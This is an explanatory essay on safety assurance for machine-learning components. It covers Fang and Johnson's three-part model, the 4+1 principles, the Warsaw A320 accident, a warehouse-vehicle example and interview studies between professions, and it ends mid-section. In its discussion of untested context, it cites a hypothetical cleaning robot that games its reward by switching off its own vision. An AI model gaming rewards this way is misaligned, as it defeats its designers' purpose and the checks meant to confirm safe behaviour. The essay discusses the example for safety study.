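# Why machine-learning assurance has no common conceptual model, and how one could help safety engineers and ML developers coordinate

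## What does it mean to assure a system that contains a learned component?

Assurance is justified confidence that a system has a required property, in this case safety, and also the work of producing that confidence. Engineers of aircraft, railways, nuclear plants and medical devices have long had methods for assuring safety, but these methods are based on the assumption that somebody wrote the software line by line from a specification that others can read. That assumption does not hold for a learned component, which is a part of a system that gets its behaviour from training on data through machine learning (ML). For example, a car may use a learned component to detect pedestrians in camera images, and nobody programmed how it responds to any particular image.

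Three professions have to work together to justify a system that contains a learned component. Safety engineers analyse how the system could hurt someone and argue that it is safe enough, ML developers build and test the learned component, and system engineers fit all the components into a working whole. In *Three Reasons Why*, a short paper from the University of York, Fang and Johnson (2019) argued that these groups agree on many of the problems but have no common picture of them, and that this makes it harder for them to communicate.

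On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully driverless vehicles, which take effect in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes the regulation as built around a "safety-case approach", which means manufacturers will have to make a documented argument that their driving systems are safe. If a driving system depends on learned components, that argument has to cover them.

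### Hazards, risk and requirements

Safety engineering starts from the whole system and what could go wrong with it. A hazard is a condition of the system that can lead to harm in unfavourable surroundings. In *The Principles of Software Safety Assurance*, Hawkins, Habli and Kelly give the examples of a car whose brakes release unintentionally and an aircraft without a stall warning. Neither is an accident in itself, since a car that loses its brakes in an empty, level car park may hurt nobody.

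Safety engineers, unlike statisticians, use "risk" to mean a combination of how often harm occurs and how severe it is, which puts a very rare reactor meltdown and a fairly common car crash on the same scale. No system has zero risk, so the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) defines a system as safe when its risk is below a tolerable level, which engineers, companies, regulators and the public have to settle together. That level depends on how the system is used, so the same aircraft has different tolerable levels of risk in commercial service and in a military role.

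A safety requirement states what a system, or some part of it, must do or must never do to keep the risk from a hazard tolerable. Engineers break a requirement on the whole system into requirements on parts such as sensors, software and brakes, so that the system meets its requirement if every part meets its own. This is called requirements decomposition, and it can fail even when every part meets its specification.

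On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed in Warsaw in heavy rain. Its spoilers and thrust reversers slow the aircraft on the runway but could cause a catastrophe in flight, so the high-level requirement allowed them to deploy only on the ground. The software had to infer this from measurements. In the simplified account of Hawkins and colleagues, the spoilers needed either more than 12 tons of weight on each main landing gear or wheels turning faster than 72 knots, and the thrust reversers needed the weight. The crew had banked the aircraft to the right against an expected cross-wind, which turned out to be a tail-wind. The aircraft came down on one gear, and the wheel hydroplaned on the wet runway and did not spin up. Neither condition was met, and the pilots could not override the software. According to an approximate analysis in Kelly's lecture slides, *Fundamental Principles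 of Software Safety Assurance*, the aircraft covered some 950 metres of the 2,800-metre runway in the twelve seconds before braking began. It hit an earth embankment, and two of the 70 people on board died. The software had worked exactly as specified, but the fault was in how the specification translated "on the ground" into weights and wheel speeds.

Kelly also uses the accident to distinguish the hazard from its environment. The hazard was an airframe running down the runway at about 170 knots without braking; the wind, the standing water and the earth wall were part of the environment. Engineers cannot control the weather, but they can specify the conditions in which they intend the system to work, such as daytime driving on dry motorways. These conditions are the system's operational design domain (ODD). An argument that the system is safe does not apply outside the ODD.

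### The safety case and the "4+1" principles

Engineers set out such an argument in a safety case, which argues from evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It lays out the claims, the evidence, and the reasoning that connects them so that others can review them. *Principled Construction of Software Safety Cases* (Hawkins, Habli and Kelly, 2013) mentions the hazard "incorrect altitude displayed". The claim would be that the software's contribution to this hazard is under control. The software could contribute by supplying wrong values or by failing to pass values on, and the argument addresses each possibility separately. Failure analyses are the evidence that no other possibilities have been missed, and test results are the evidence about each one. A reviewer who doubts the claim can then say whether they doubt the list of possibilities or the tests.

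What must a safety case for software cover? Standards for aircraft, trains and cars differ in vocabulary and in detail, but Hawkins and colleagues found the same few principles underneath them, which they call the 4+1 model:

- Principle 1: developers must define software safety requirements that address the ways in which the software could contribute to system hazards.
- Principle 2: the intent of those requirements must survive every step of decomposition.
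- Principle 3: the software must satisfy the requirements.
- Principle 4: developers must identify and mitigate any hazardous behaviour of the software, including behaviour that the requirements did not foresee.
- Principle 4+1: the confidence established in the other four must be in proportion to the software's contribution to system risk.

The Warsaw accident involved a breach of principle 2, and a 2005 incident on a Boeing 777 out of Perth illustrates principle 4. The 777's software had correctly ignored a failed accelerometer for years, but its designers had not foreseen that after a restart it would no longer treat that accelerometer as faulty. When the backup failed too, the software started using the broken one again. Principle 4+1 is numbered that way because it applies to each of the others. At the British nuclear station Sizewell B, a hard-wired protection system backs up the computerised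 one and fails in different ways, so the regulator's case could require less confidence in the software than if the software had been the only protection.

### How an ML developer works

ML developers work in a loop, which *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019) describes in four stages. The developer first collects data, such as camera images, and people label them, for example by marking where a pedestrian appears. Where real examples are scarce, costly or dangerous to collect, the developer adds artificial ones. The developer also sets part of the data aside for later testing.

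In the second stage, training, the developer chooses a type of model and a loss function, which measures how far the model's outputs are from the labels. An algorithm then adjusts the model's numerical parameters to reduce the loss; a deep neural network has millions or billions of these parameters. In the third stage, the developer tests the trained model on the held-out data, because a model can do well on the images it was trained on and still do poorly on new ones. If the error is too high, the developer revises the data or the training and tries again. If the error is acceptable, engineers put the model into the system and monitor it, and they can use data from operation to begin another round of development.

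Training always produces an approximate result. It rarely brings the loss to zero, and even zero loss on the training data would guarantee nothing about performance on the images that arrive after deployment. Mathematical bounds on the error exist, but the National Academies report notes that they depend on assumptions that do not hold in practice. According to the same report, a 5 per cent error rate counts as excellent on ImageNet, a standard test of image classification, whereas current methods for safety-critical software allow failure rates below one in a billion. The comparison is rough, since mislabelling one image is a different event from the failure of a subsystem, but it shows how far apart the two fields' starting points are.

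The training data also matter to the safety argument because they take the place of a written rule. In ordinary software, developers turn a requirement into a design and the design into code, and a reviewer can compare them. But nobody can write down a rule for deciding which patterns of pixels show a person, which is why the developer used machine learning. Ashmore and colleagues therefore treat the labelled examples as an encoding of the requirements. This means a labelling choice that looks clerical can be a safety decision. If the people labelling warehouse images leave out anyone half hidden behind a pallet, the detector learns to ignore such people, and that decision will not appear in any requirements document.

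The data make up a large part of the specification, though the loss function and the pass mark on the held-out test also shape the result. The data tend to define the operating conditions as well. A safety engineer expects those conditions to be written down in an operational design domain (ODD). According to the National Academies report, ML research often leaves the range of environments implicit in whatever the training or test data cover, and many projects use data gathered for another purpose.

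### What the three professions owe one another

The division of work below is cleaner than the one in most companies, where one person may hold two of these roles.

| | Produces | Is answerable for | Needs from the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety engineer | Hazard and risk analysis, safety requirements, the safety case | The claim that the risk of the whole system is tolerable | The architecture and the ODD (system engineer); how the learned component fails, how often and in what conditions (ML developer) |
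| ML developer | Data sets, the trained model, test results | The learned component's meeting the requirements placed on it | Requirements in terms that a test can measure (safety engineer); sensor properties, operating conditions and time limits (system engineer) |
| System engineer | Architecture, interfaces, the integrated system | All components working together within the ODD | Which functions need a backup or extra rigour (safety engineer); the accuracy, speed and known limits of the learned component (ML developer) |

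The difficulties begin in the last column. A safety engineer cannot finish a hazard analysis without knowing how the detector fails, but the ML developer needs that analysis to know which failures to look for, so the work has to go back and forth between them.

### One requirement, two warehouse vehicles

Fang and Johnson explain what changes with a learned component by comparing two vehicles. Automated guided vehicles have been used for more than thirty years for jobs such as moving warehouse stock. They follow preplanned paths on a fixed map, away from people. A self-guided vehicle chooses its own path, updates a model of its surroundings and works among people. Both must avoid collisions, but the self-guided vehicle must also distinguish people from everything else. The speeds, distances and wordings that follow are illustrative and do not come from their paper.

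Suppose a fixed-route vehicle travels at 1.5 metres per second and stops when a proximity sensor fires. The hazard is that it moves towards an object that is too close for it to stop in time. The system safety requirement is that it shall stop before touching any object on its path. If the sensor and electronics take 0.2 seconds to react, the vehicle travels 0.3 metres before it starts braking. If the brakes then decelerate it at 1.5 m/s², it travels another 0.75 metres. It therefore needs 1.05 metres to stop, so a sensor that fires at 1.5 metres leaves a margin of 0.45 metres. The system requirement can be divided into requirements for the sensor's range, the electronics' delay and the brakes' deceleration. A technician can test each one separately, and if all three are met, it follows from the calculation that the vehicle stops in time.

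Fang and Johnson put the sensing part into symbols. In slightly simplified notation, S is the real state of affairs (an object is there or it is not), X is the sensor, and Ŝ(X) is the data it delivers. Then

Ŝ(X) + ε = S

where ε is the sensor's error. Engineers can study what causes ε and put a bound on it, so a requirement on the data becomes a requirement on the sensor, and tests of the sensor supply the evidence.

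The self-guided vehicle travels between shelves at 2 metres per second. It would never move if it stopped for every nearby object, so it has to pass close to racks while giving people room. The hazard is that it moves towards a person too fast to stop before reaching them, and the system safety requirement is that it shall stop before touching a person. With the same brakes and half a second to process images, it needs about 2.3 metres to stop, so the system engineer asks for every person to be detected at 3 metres or more.

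Up to this point the arithmetic is of the same kind. But a camera delivers a grid of red, green and blue values, and none of them means "person". Some further process F has to lead from the image to the person:

F(Ŝ(X)) + δ = S

Here δ is the error of the processing, and it is much harder to bound than ε. Engineers cannot work out F by hand, so they approximate it with machine learning, and the approximation is sensitive to the data distribution, the camera's accuracy and the model's parameters. Even with a perfect camera, δ would still be unknown. The equations are a sketch that nobody could calculate with as they stand, and a proximity sensor, too, only infers an object from a physical signal. But an engineer can trace the proximity sensor's error to its causes and limit it, whereas with the learned detector, the engineer can trace the requirement only as far as F.

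The requirement does not say how often, for how long or in which conditions the detector may miss a person within 3 metres, or what data and tests would show that it does no worse. The ML developer now has to answer these questions, and an ordinary test score is not enough. Suppose the detector finds 99 per cent of the people in 10,000 held-out images with one person in each. If the 100 misses are scattered frames, the detector will probably find the person in the next image, a fraction of a second later. But if nearly all of them show someone crouching at a low shelf, the vehicle will drive at that person every time.

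The ML developer can find out which of the two it is, but the safety engineer has to judge how much it matters, because they know what the vehicle weighs and how often people crouch in the aisles. The system engineer might change the question by adding a proximity sensor as an independent emergency stop, much as at Sizewell B. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, advise that the requirements on a learned component should reflect any such backup, since less may then need to be proved about that component. Similar problems arise outside this invented warehouse example. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), for instance, presents a full safety case for a learned pedestrian detector in a car's emergency brake.

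In the 4+1 model, the difficulty concerns principle 2. Existing standards rely on lower-level requirements that preserve the intent of the higher-level ones. Fang and Johnson argue that a learned component does not allow decomposition in this traditional sense, so current practice does not directly apply. They sorted the resulting challenges into a three-part model and proposed it as a shared model for all three professions.

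## What did the 2019 proposal say was missing, and does its diagnosis still hold?

In their 2019 proposal, a six-page workshop paper, Fang and Johnson wrote that machine-learning assurance lacked, in their view, a picture of how the existing work fits together. Researchers had by then published several ways of arguing that a learned component is safe. John Rushby had written a report on the assurance of AI software in 1988, when he was concerned with "knowledge-based" programs, and Fang and Johnson thought that many of the issues he raised were still open thirty years later. One of these was how to measure software in a way that accounts for its developers, surroundings and purpose as well as its code. They also thought that ML worsens long-standing difficulties for safety engineers, such as deciding how much evidence is enough for a claim and making sure that assumptions about the whole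 system reach the people who build its parts.

Fang and Johnson argue that the professions have no common picture of the problems and that this hinders communication. They promise that with a shared model, the professions could coordinate their work and so improve the quality and safety of the system. They use the literature to argue that a common picture is missing, but they offer no interviews, survey or project history to show that its absence hinders communication. They also did not try the model on a project to test whether it has the promised benefits.

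### Outcome, process and relationship

Fang and Johnson find that every definition of assurance in safety standards takes at least one of three perspectives. Assurance as an outcome is the reasoning for why a system is safe. This reasoning may begin in the developers' heads, but they usually have to record it in test reports, risk analyses and a safety case so that auditors and regulators can examine it. Assurance as a process is the work that leads to this reasoning, including the engineering that reduces risk, which some people call "ensurance", and the documentation of that engineering. Assurance as a relationship holds between the person who makes the argument and the person they want to persuade, as in "I assure you that...".

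Standards leave much of the relationship between an engineer and the official who checks the work implicit. In aviation, both know who has to convince whom, and they share enough background to leave a lot unsaid. Suppose instead that an ML developer tells a safety engineer that a pedestrian detector found 97 per cent of the people in a test set. Another ML developer would probably ask how the team collected the test set and which people the detector missed. The safety engineer may not know to ask, and the ML developer may not realise that a hazard analysis depends on the answers.

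This perspective seems closest to the communication problem that Fang and Johnson diagnose, but they develop it least. They note that people will need a new way of thinking about trust when AI assists or replaces humans, and they put that outside their paper's scope. Their three-part model covers arguments and tests, which belong to the outcome and the process.

### Why a requirement on "person" stops at F

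For a proximity sensor, the true distance is the reading plus an error. Fang and Johnson write Q(Ŝ(X), ε) for sensor data that are accurate to within ε. If engineers can bound ε, they can derive the sensor's requirement by simple arithmetic. The fixed-route warehouse vehicle needed 1.05 metres to stop. If tests show that its sensor is never wrong by more than 5 centimetres, the sensor has to fire at a reading of 1.10 metres so that the vehicle has enough room to stop even in the worst case.

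For a camera that has to find people, the full formula has one error nested inside the other:

F(Q(Ŝ(X), ε)) + δ = S

As before, F turns the image into a verdict on whether a person is there, and δ is F's error. Engineers can still measure the camera's error ε, for instance as noise in the pixel values. But to derive a requirement on the camera from one on S, they would also need to know how much the verdict can change when the image changes by ε.

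With the proximity sensor, a 5-centimetre error in the reading is a 5-centimetre error in the distance. Nobody has such a conversion for a typical neural network. *Making the Case for Safety of Machine Learning in Highly Automated Driving* (Burton, Gauerhof and Heinzemann, 2017) discusses adversarial examples, images that look to a person much like others the network has seen but that the network places in a completely different class with high confidence. A tight bound on the camera's error therefore does not give a bound on δ.

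The size of δ also depends on the surroundings. Suppose a detector misses 1 per cent of standing people and 40 per cent of crouching people. If one person in a hundred is crouching, it misses about 1.4 per cent of people overall. In a warehouse where one in ten is crouching, the same detector with the same parameters misses almost 5 per cent.

The notation also hides the fact that a distance can be slightly wrong, while the verdict "a person is there" is either right or wrong. For that verdict, the only bound on δ that would help is zero. An ML developer can instead offer an error rate, which always refers to some collection of cases.

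Fang and Johnson conclude that F is sensitive to too many things for safety requirements to pass through it. That seems a little too strong, because engineers can place requirements on a learned component. Burton and colleagues, for example, suggest requiring a detector to locate people from a given distance, to a given sideways accuracy, with set rates of misses and false alarms. But the guarantee does not pass through F, because the measured rates hold for the test data and matter for safety only under further assumptions, such as that the car can still brake for a person it detects 10 metres ahead.

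### Three places where the argument breaks

Fang and Johnson derive three challenges, labelled P1, P2 and P3, from this failure of decomposition. Each is a missing link in the safety argument.

P1 is the challenge of tests specified without considering the context. Standards call for tests such as timing analysis and code verification. In conventional software, passing them helps show that the software meets its low-level requirements, and this in turn helps show that it meets the high-level ones, because engineers can trace the connection. A learned component can pass the same tests and still behave dangerously. Fang and Johnson's example is reward hacking, in which a system that learns from rewards finds a way to earn them that defeats the designer's purpose. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Dario Amodei and others imagined a cleaning robot that is rewarded when it sees no mess,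 and so could earn its reward by switching off its own vision. It could do this even if its code had no bugs and always ran on time.

Conventional software can also pass its tests and still be unsafe, as the Warsaw accident showed. Fang and Johnson admit this in a footnote, but add, without giving any measurement, that the uncertainty is "exponentially" greater with ML.

P2 is the reverse: somebody has specified a context but provided no tests. Fang and Johnson criticise three earlier works on ML assurance for this, each of which describes conditions under which a learned component's behaviour would stay within bounds. Chiara Picardi and others (2019) argued from the performance of ML in medical diagnosis. Burton, Gauerhof and Heinzemann argued from the causes of a detector's insufficiencies, and they divided their main claim into five smaller ones, including "The function is robust against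 distributional shift in the environment". Distributional shift means that the situations a component meets in use differ from those in its training data. It is hard to avoid on the road, because pedestrians' appearance changes over the years and drivers behave differently once automated cars are around them. Fang and Johnson object that it is unclear how anyone could collect evidence for the claim.

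They also write that these works gave no test options at all, which is unfair to Burton and colleagues. Their 2017 paper has a section on possible evidence, including coverage of known critical scenarios in the training data, maps of the image regions that most influenced a classification, tests on selected real and synthetic images, and checks against radar while the car is driving. But Burton and colleagues expected this evidence to require entirely new verification techniques, and somebody would have to demonstrate that the techniques worked. In a 2019 follow-up, Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues wrote that demonstrating the performance of such algorithms was not trivial and that no consensus had yet formed. The criticism was therefore right about the state of the field.

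The third work fits P2 less well. Douthwaite and Kelly (2018), in *Safety-Critical Software and Safety-Critical Artificial Intelligence*, wrote about Bayesian networks, which represent part of the world as variables linked by probabilities. Developers often build them from both operational data and expert judgement, so the data and the structure of the model both affect how the software behaves. Douthwaite and Kelly proposed a set of "viewpoints" that combine the concerns of AI practitioners with those of conventional software assurance, and they thought much of this would apply to other kinds of AI. The viewpoints sound much like the common picture that Fang and Johnson called for a year later, but Fang and Johnson do not discuss whether the viewpoints could already serve as one.

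P3 is the challenge of connecting claims about the learned component to the safety argument for the whole system. Burton and colleagues' main claim was that the remaining risk from the detector's insufficiencies is acceptable. Fang and Johnson compare this to using reliability as a measure of safety. A detector may meet its target and still be dangerous if the few people it misses are all children stepping off the kerb, or fall short of it harmlessly if the people it misses are all on a distant pavement.

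Burton and colleagues would probably have agreed. They wrote that nobody can settle whether an ML function is safe without understanding the surrounding system in detail, and that a system-level argument has to supply the detector's performance requirements and its share of the risk. They left that argument to others because it involved large unsolved problems. So P3 correctly identifies work that remained to be done, but Burton and colleagues already knew it was needed.

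The missing connection also helps explain why the two fields accept such different error rates. If a detector processes ten images a second, each showing a person, and misses 1 per cent of them, it fails 360 times an hour, whereas a safety standard may allow one unsafe failure in ten million operating hours. McDermid and Jia (2020) point out in *Safety of Artificial Intelligence* that the standard's figure applies to the whole system, while the developer's applies to only one algorithm. They think backups and a diversity of methods can reconcile the two figures in some cases, but say that showing how will take more work.

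Fang and Johnson propose that engineers keep decomposing requirements, but by safety properties of the domain instead of by hardware and software functions. People in a warehouse, for instance, have habits that keep them out of the path of a fixed-route vehicle. These habits stop working once the vehicle chooses its own path, so its designers have to prevent collisions in some other way. They similarly point out that the statistic that humans cause 94 per cent of road accidents leaves out the accidents that human drivers prevented, which a car that replaces the driver has to prevent too. This is good advice, but Fang and Johnson give no procedure for finding such properties or for checking that the list is complete.

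### Sorting problems into the three parts

Fang and Johnson want a picture of where existing issues and solutions "fit in", so it is reasonable to see where some concrete problems fit. All the problems below except the last are invented.

Suppose a project requires its detector to have a recall of 99 per cent, which means it must find 99 of every 100 people present. The team chose the figure because the previous product had achieved it, and nobody linked it to a hazard. This is a clear example of P3. It is also an example of P1, because the requirement does not say in what light, at what distance or among which people the detector must reach 99 per cent, so the test lacks a context. Fixing one gap would not fix the other.

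Mislabelled data are harder to classify. Suppose that in the warehouse example, the test labels also leave out people half hidden behind a pallet. The detector passes its test, but the vehicle drives at half-hidden people, which looks like P1. It could also be described as P2, because the team claimed its data represented the warehouse and had no test for this claim, or as P3, because nobody had derived the labelling rule from the hazard of hitting a person. All three descriptions are correct, but they leave out the labelling error itself.

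Distribution shift is the paper's example of P2, and it remains P2 as long as the team has only a claim of robustness. If the ML developer then adds artificial fog to the test images and measures how much recall falls, the team has a test, but nobody has established how thick the fog gets where the vehicles will operate or whether the artificial fog resembles it. Adding the test has moved the problem from P2 to P1.

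The last case comes from Burton and colleagues, who warn that a learned component can depend on details of the surrounding system, such as the camera's lens or mounting height. Suppose a team's argument has a stated context, suitable tests and a clear link to the hazard, but a year later a system engineer fits a cheaper lens. The argument was complete when the team wrote it, but it is no longer true. This could fall under P1, as a test whose context has changed, but the model has no part for keeping an argument valid over time.

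The categories overlap because they sort gaps in an argument rather than technical faults, and one fault can cause several gaps. Fang and Johnson say that their categories follow the reasons why the challenges occur, but P1 and P2 describe the same missing link, between a test and a context, from its two ends, and P3 describes the link from the component to the system. The model is therefore poor at classifying the problems of ML and more useful as a set of questions about a particular claim. In what conditions does this test result count? What test would support this statement about the conditions? Which hazard is the result relevant to? A safety engineer can ask an ML developer these questions without knowing how the training works, and the developer can ask the safety engineer the same questions.

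### The semantic gap and a second model from York

The labelling example also shows how hard it is to turn what people want from a system into something a developer can build and test, a difficulty that comes before any of the three parts. McDermid and Jia call it the semantic gap, a term from a 2020 paper that McDermid wrote with Simon Burton and others. It is the difference between a system's intended behaviour and its specified behaviour. Their example is the requirement that an AI system should perform better than a human. Most people would understand this, but an ML developer would still not know which humans to compare the system with, on which tasks, or what error rate the requirement implies for a camera-based detector.

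Conventional software has this gap too. At Warsaw, it was between "on the ground" and the conditions on weight and wheel speed that were meant to represent it. An investigator could find that mistake afterwards by reading the specification. But with a learned component, much of the specification is in the training data, so engineers may not notice that it differs from what they intended until the system misbehaves.

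A year after Fang and Johnson, McDermid and Jia, also at the University of York, made much the same diagnosis. They wrote that the safety and AI communities were having little effect on each other, partly because they lacked common terminology and a framework for collaboration, and they offered their own model for bridging these gaps. Their agreement is weak confirmation, because McDermid and Jia drew on their experience in the Assuring Autonomy International Programme, which had also supported Fang and Johnson's work. Their reference list does not include the earlier paper.

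They call their model an "AI sandwich". The top layer is system safety, where safety engineers identify hazards and derive requirements from them. In the middle layer, ML developers collect data, then train and test the component against these requirements. The bottom layer is conventional software engineering, which checks the program code. Requirements pass down from the top layer, evidence comes back up from the other two, and the work cycles between the top two layers. Unlike Fang and Johnson's parts, which sort the gaps in an argument, these layers divide up tasks.

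McDermid and Jia illustrated the layers with a system that recommends treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The system used reinforcement learning, meaning that it learned from rewards which action to take in each situation. Its recommendations included doses of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Clinicians consider a sudden large change in dose dangerous because it can make blood pressure jump or collapse, or disturb the heart's rhythm. The first version of the system recommended such a change at some point in treatment for 35 per cent of patients, whereas the hospital records showed that clinicians had made one for 2.6 per cent.

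After identifying sudden dose changes as a hazard, the researchers looked for causes in how the system learned. The system's description of the patient did not include the change in dose since the previous step, so it had no information about whether a recommendation was a sudden large change. It also received no penalty for such changes. The researchers added the change in dose to the description and a penalty for changes above 0.75 micrograms per kilogram per minute. After retraining, the share of patients with a sudden large change fell to 7.87 per cent.

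This result counts against the strong claim that safety requirements cannot pass through a learned component, because here a requirement was traced from a clinical hazard to a term in the function that training minimises, and the effect was measured. But 7.87 per cent is still three times the clinicians' rate, and the requirement was only for a rate "closer" to theirs. McDermid and Jia leave out the safety argument for brevity and do not argue that the remaining risk is tolerable. Comparison with clinicians cannot settle whether it is, since the paper cites evidence that clinicians' own use of these drugs is not the best possible. In the terms of the 2019 model, McDermid and Jia connected the component to a hazard but not to a claim about the safety of the whole system.

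The bottom layer of the same case study illustrates P1. The researchers ran their code through Pylint, a tool that finds programming errors and untidy style and scores the program out of ten. This check is worth doing because an error in the code can undermine every other result, but the version that made sudden changes for 35 per cent of patients could still have had a perfect score.

McDermid and Jia note that reinforcement learning made it fairly easy to add a safety constraint, and they warn that other kinds of ML may be harder to constrain. Their case study also does not test whether the conceptual model improves collaboration. That would require a comparison with people who did the same work without it.

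### Practice against the 4+1 principles

Six years after Fang and Johnson's proposal, Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025) examined what it would take to assure autonomous systems with AI to the same standard as conventional safety-critical systems. Their paper for the 2026 Safety-Critical Systems Symposium, *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, identifies gaps in assurance that engineers would have to close first. They look for the causes of these gaps in the uncertainty of assurance arguments, which they do not think engineers can remove entirely.

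The table uses the 4+1 principles to check how many such gaps the 2019 model can accommodate. For each principle, it shows which part of the model, if any, would cover a shortfall. The examples in the middle column come from the cases and papers above.

| Principle | Example of a shortfall with a learned component | Place in the three-part model |
|---|---|---|
| 1: requirements address the software's contribution to hazards | Engineers cannot show that they have thought of every dangerous situation on an open road | None |
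| 2: the intent survives decomposition | "Detect people" becomes a set of labels that leaves out the half-hidden | P3, for the lost link to the hazard |
| 3: the software satisfies its requirements | Nobody has an accepted test for robustness to distribution shift | P2 |
| 4: developers find and mitigate hazardous behaviour | A robot passes its code checks and games its reward | P1 |
| 4+1: confidence is in proportion to risk | Nobody has ranked ML methods by how much risk they remove | None |

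The 2019 model fits the middle of the table well. Fang and Johnson built it around the loss of decomposition, and its three parts describe what happens to an argument after that loss. The difficulties they saw with tests and with the link to the system remain.

The model doesn't cover the first row because each part of the model assumes that somebody already has a test, a context or a claim. Nobody has any of these for a hazard that nobody has thought of. Burton and colleagues give this problem considerable weight. They recommend causal models, which represent how conditions in the environment and the system cause particular effects, so that engineers can judge more rigorously whether a set of safety requirements is complete and consistent.

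The last row concerns how much confidence is enough. Conventional standards often handle this with safety integrity levels, which rank a system's potential risk and require stricter methods, such as more thorough testing, at higher levels. McDermid and Jia doubt that this can work for the training and testing of a learned component. Developers know several ways to make a component more robust, but nobody has shown that one reduces risk more than another, so the methods cannot yet be ranked and assigned to levels. A team could answer all three of Fang and Johnson's questions about a claim and still not know whether the evidence is strong enough for a car as opposed to a warehouse vehicle.

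Assurance uncertainty means that people do not know whether their assurance argument is complete and valid. Burton and colleagues expect some of it to remain whatever engineers do, because the systems and their environments are so complex. They therefore want assurance to be iterative and "reflective", so that engineers keep revisiting the argument and are open about how strong its claims are. The 2019 model could help a team list the links missing at a given moment, but it has no way to show that a link is present but weak.

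The model also largely leaves out people. In *Assurance of AI and autonomous technology in complex environments*, Preston, Sujan and Habli (2025) criticise safety assurance for often taking a narrow, technology-driven view and concentrating on measures such as overall performance, although the systems operate among people and organisations. Fang and Johnson's examples of missing context are all technical, and they set aside the relationship perspective, which would have included people. One could still stretch "context" in P1 to include a crew that has to take over from an autonomous ship, or a manager who decides how many people are on watch.

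Hardly any later work seems to have adopted the three-part model or criticised it in print. York's most developed method for assuring learned components, AMLAS, is structured around the stages of ML development rather than P1 to P3. *Safety assurance of Machine Learning for autonomous systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and Picardi, 2025) presented it in a reliability engineering journal as recently as 2025. With Douthwaite and Kelly's viewpoints and the AI sandwich, that makes at least four frameworks from authors with York connections alone. In 2019 Fang and Johnson said that the field had no unifying picture of the problem. It now has several candidates, but their complaint still stands because none has become the common one.

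## What evidence is there that safety engineers and ML developers fail to understand each other?

Fang and Johnson gave no evidence that the lack of a common conceptual model hinders communication, so the evidence has to come from other research. The best test would be to separately ask the safety engineer and the ML developer on one project about the same decision and compare their answers. None of the researchers discussed below report doing this. One team interviewed people from both professions about technical problems rather than communication. Others asked about communication, but in teams of data scientists and software engineers, so their results apply to safety engineers only by analogy.

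An unsolved problem can also look like a misunderstanding. If a safety engineer asks how many snowy images a training set needs and the ML developer doesn't know, the two may still understand each other. A shared model would help them only if one knows something the other needs, or if they are using the same words for different things.

### Ten interviews about data and monitors

The most direct evidence comes from *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* (Heyn, Knauss and colleagues, 2023), for which a Swedish team interviewed ten people who work on safety-critical systems with learned components. (A runtime monitor is a program that checks a learned component while it runs.) Eight worked at five companies, in telecommunication networks, cars, automated driving, industrial cameras and deep learning for small connected devices. The other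 two were academics who had worked with ML in industry. Each interview lasted 60 to 90 minutes, and the researchers sorted the answers into 17 challenges in six groups, such as "unclear design domain" and "unsuitable safety standards".

Several interviewees described requirements that gave them little help in choosing training data. One mentioned a requirement that images shall contain a road, without specifying what kind. A function developer working on perception systems recalled an agreement to collect data under "varying weather conditions" and asked, "What does that mean?" Another developer wanted to know how much of the data should show darkness, rain or snow. Four interviewees said they lacked guidelines for selecting data, and Heyn and colleagues suggest that teams may be following old, poorly documented habits. Six said that data selection had become disconnected from the requirements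 because nobody had specified how varied the data should be or when the dataset would be complete.

In the warehouse example, "detect people" similarly became a set of labels that left out anyone half hidden. A requirement for "varying weather conditions" would look reasonable in a safety document, but a developer could claim to have met it with 10,000 images taken in sunshine and ten in drizzle.

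Five interviewees said that the safety standards their companies used gave no suitable guidance on developing ML. One of them, a principal engineer, explained that ISO 26262, the main functional safety standard for cars, helps engineers determine how many hardware faults per hour are acceptable, but for software it only prescribes a process. A requirements engineer added that the standard doesn't cover whether the training data are representative. These interviews predate ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification on AI safety in road vehicles, so the complaint may be partly out of date for cars.

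The two professions seem to have agreed on some points. A functional safety manager said people need to understand the context for which they can use the training data. The developer who had asked about darkness and snow said that of course the operational design domain (ODD) translates into data requirements. Both wanted the conditions of use to determine the data, and three interviewees said these conditions were unclear. This agreement fits Fang and Johnson's observation that the professions agree on many of the problems, but it is not evidence that they misunderstand each other.

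The interviewees' remarks about confidence come closer to that. Many learned components attach a confidence score to each output, and engineers would like a runtime monitor to use it. The same developer asked which score one needs to be sure of a correct classification. The safety manager agreed that people call confidence important, but asked, "But what can actually go wrong here?" The developer wanted a number, while the safety manager wanted to know what failure could occur. However, each was answering an interviewer, and they may never have met.

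The study has other limits. Only two of the ten interviewees were safety specialists: the safety manager and an academic who studies driver assistance systems. Company contacts suggested whom to interview. The interview guide covered training data and monitors but had no section on how the professions communicate. The published quotations also give little evidence about the ML side, because none comes from the ML model developer, the data scientist or the neural-network researcher. Almost half of the quotations in the results come from the developer who asked about snow. The two academics, one in functional safety and one in neural networks, took part in the same European research project, but Heyn and colleagues do not compare their accounts.

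The interviews therefore show trouble where safety requirements should become data requirements, which is where Fang and Johnson expected it. They do not show how much of this trouble comes from the two professions misunderstanding each other.

### Data scientists and software engineers

There is more research on how data scientists work with software engineers. For *Collaboration Challenges in Building ML-Enabled Systems*, Nahar, Zhou and colleagues (2022) interviewed 45 people from 28 organisations for 30 to 60 minutes each. They diagrammed each organisation's structure and responsibilities and marked where problems had occurred. Of the 45, 23 worked mainly on ML and nine on software engineering, and the rest were managers, operations staff, domain experts and others. The list of roles has no category for safety engineers.

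The problems fell into four areas: communication, documentation, engineering and process. People in different roles had different assumptions, priorities and terminology. Model requirements were often too vague or changed over time, and data scientists had to keep explaining to others what ML could realistically do. The interviews describe how teams worked in 2021 or earlier, and the tools and models have changed a great deal since.

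*Exploring Collaboration and Communication Challenges in ML Engineering Teams*, a more recent study, reports many of the same problems. Azamnouri, Haug and colleagues (2026) spoke to 12 practitioners at a global semiconductor company that uses ML for tasks such as finding defects in images. Six were data scientists, and the others were software and system developers, an ML engineer, a process engineer and a physicist. The researchers asked directly about communication and identified 16 challenges.

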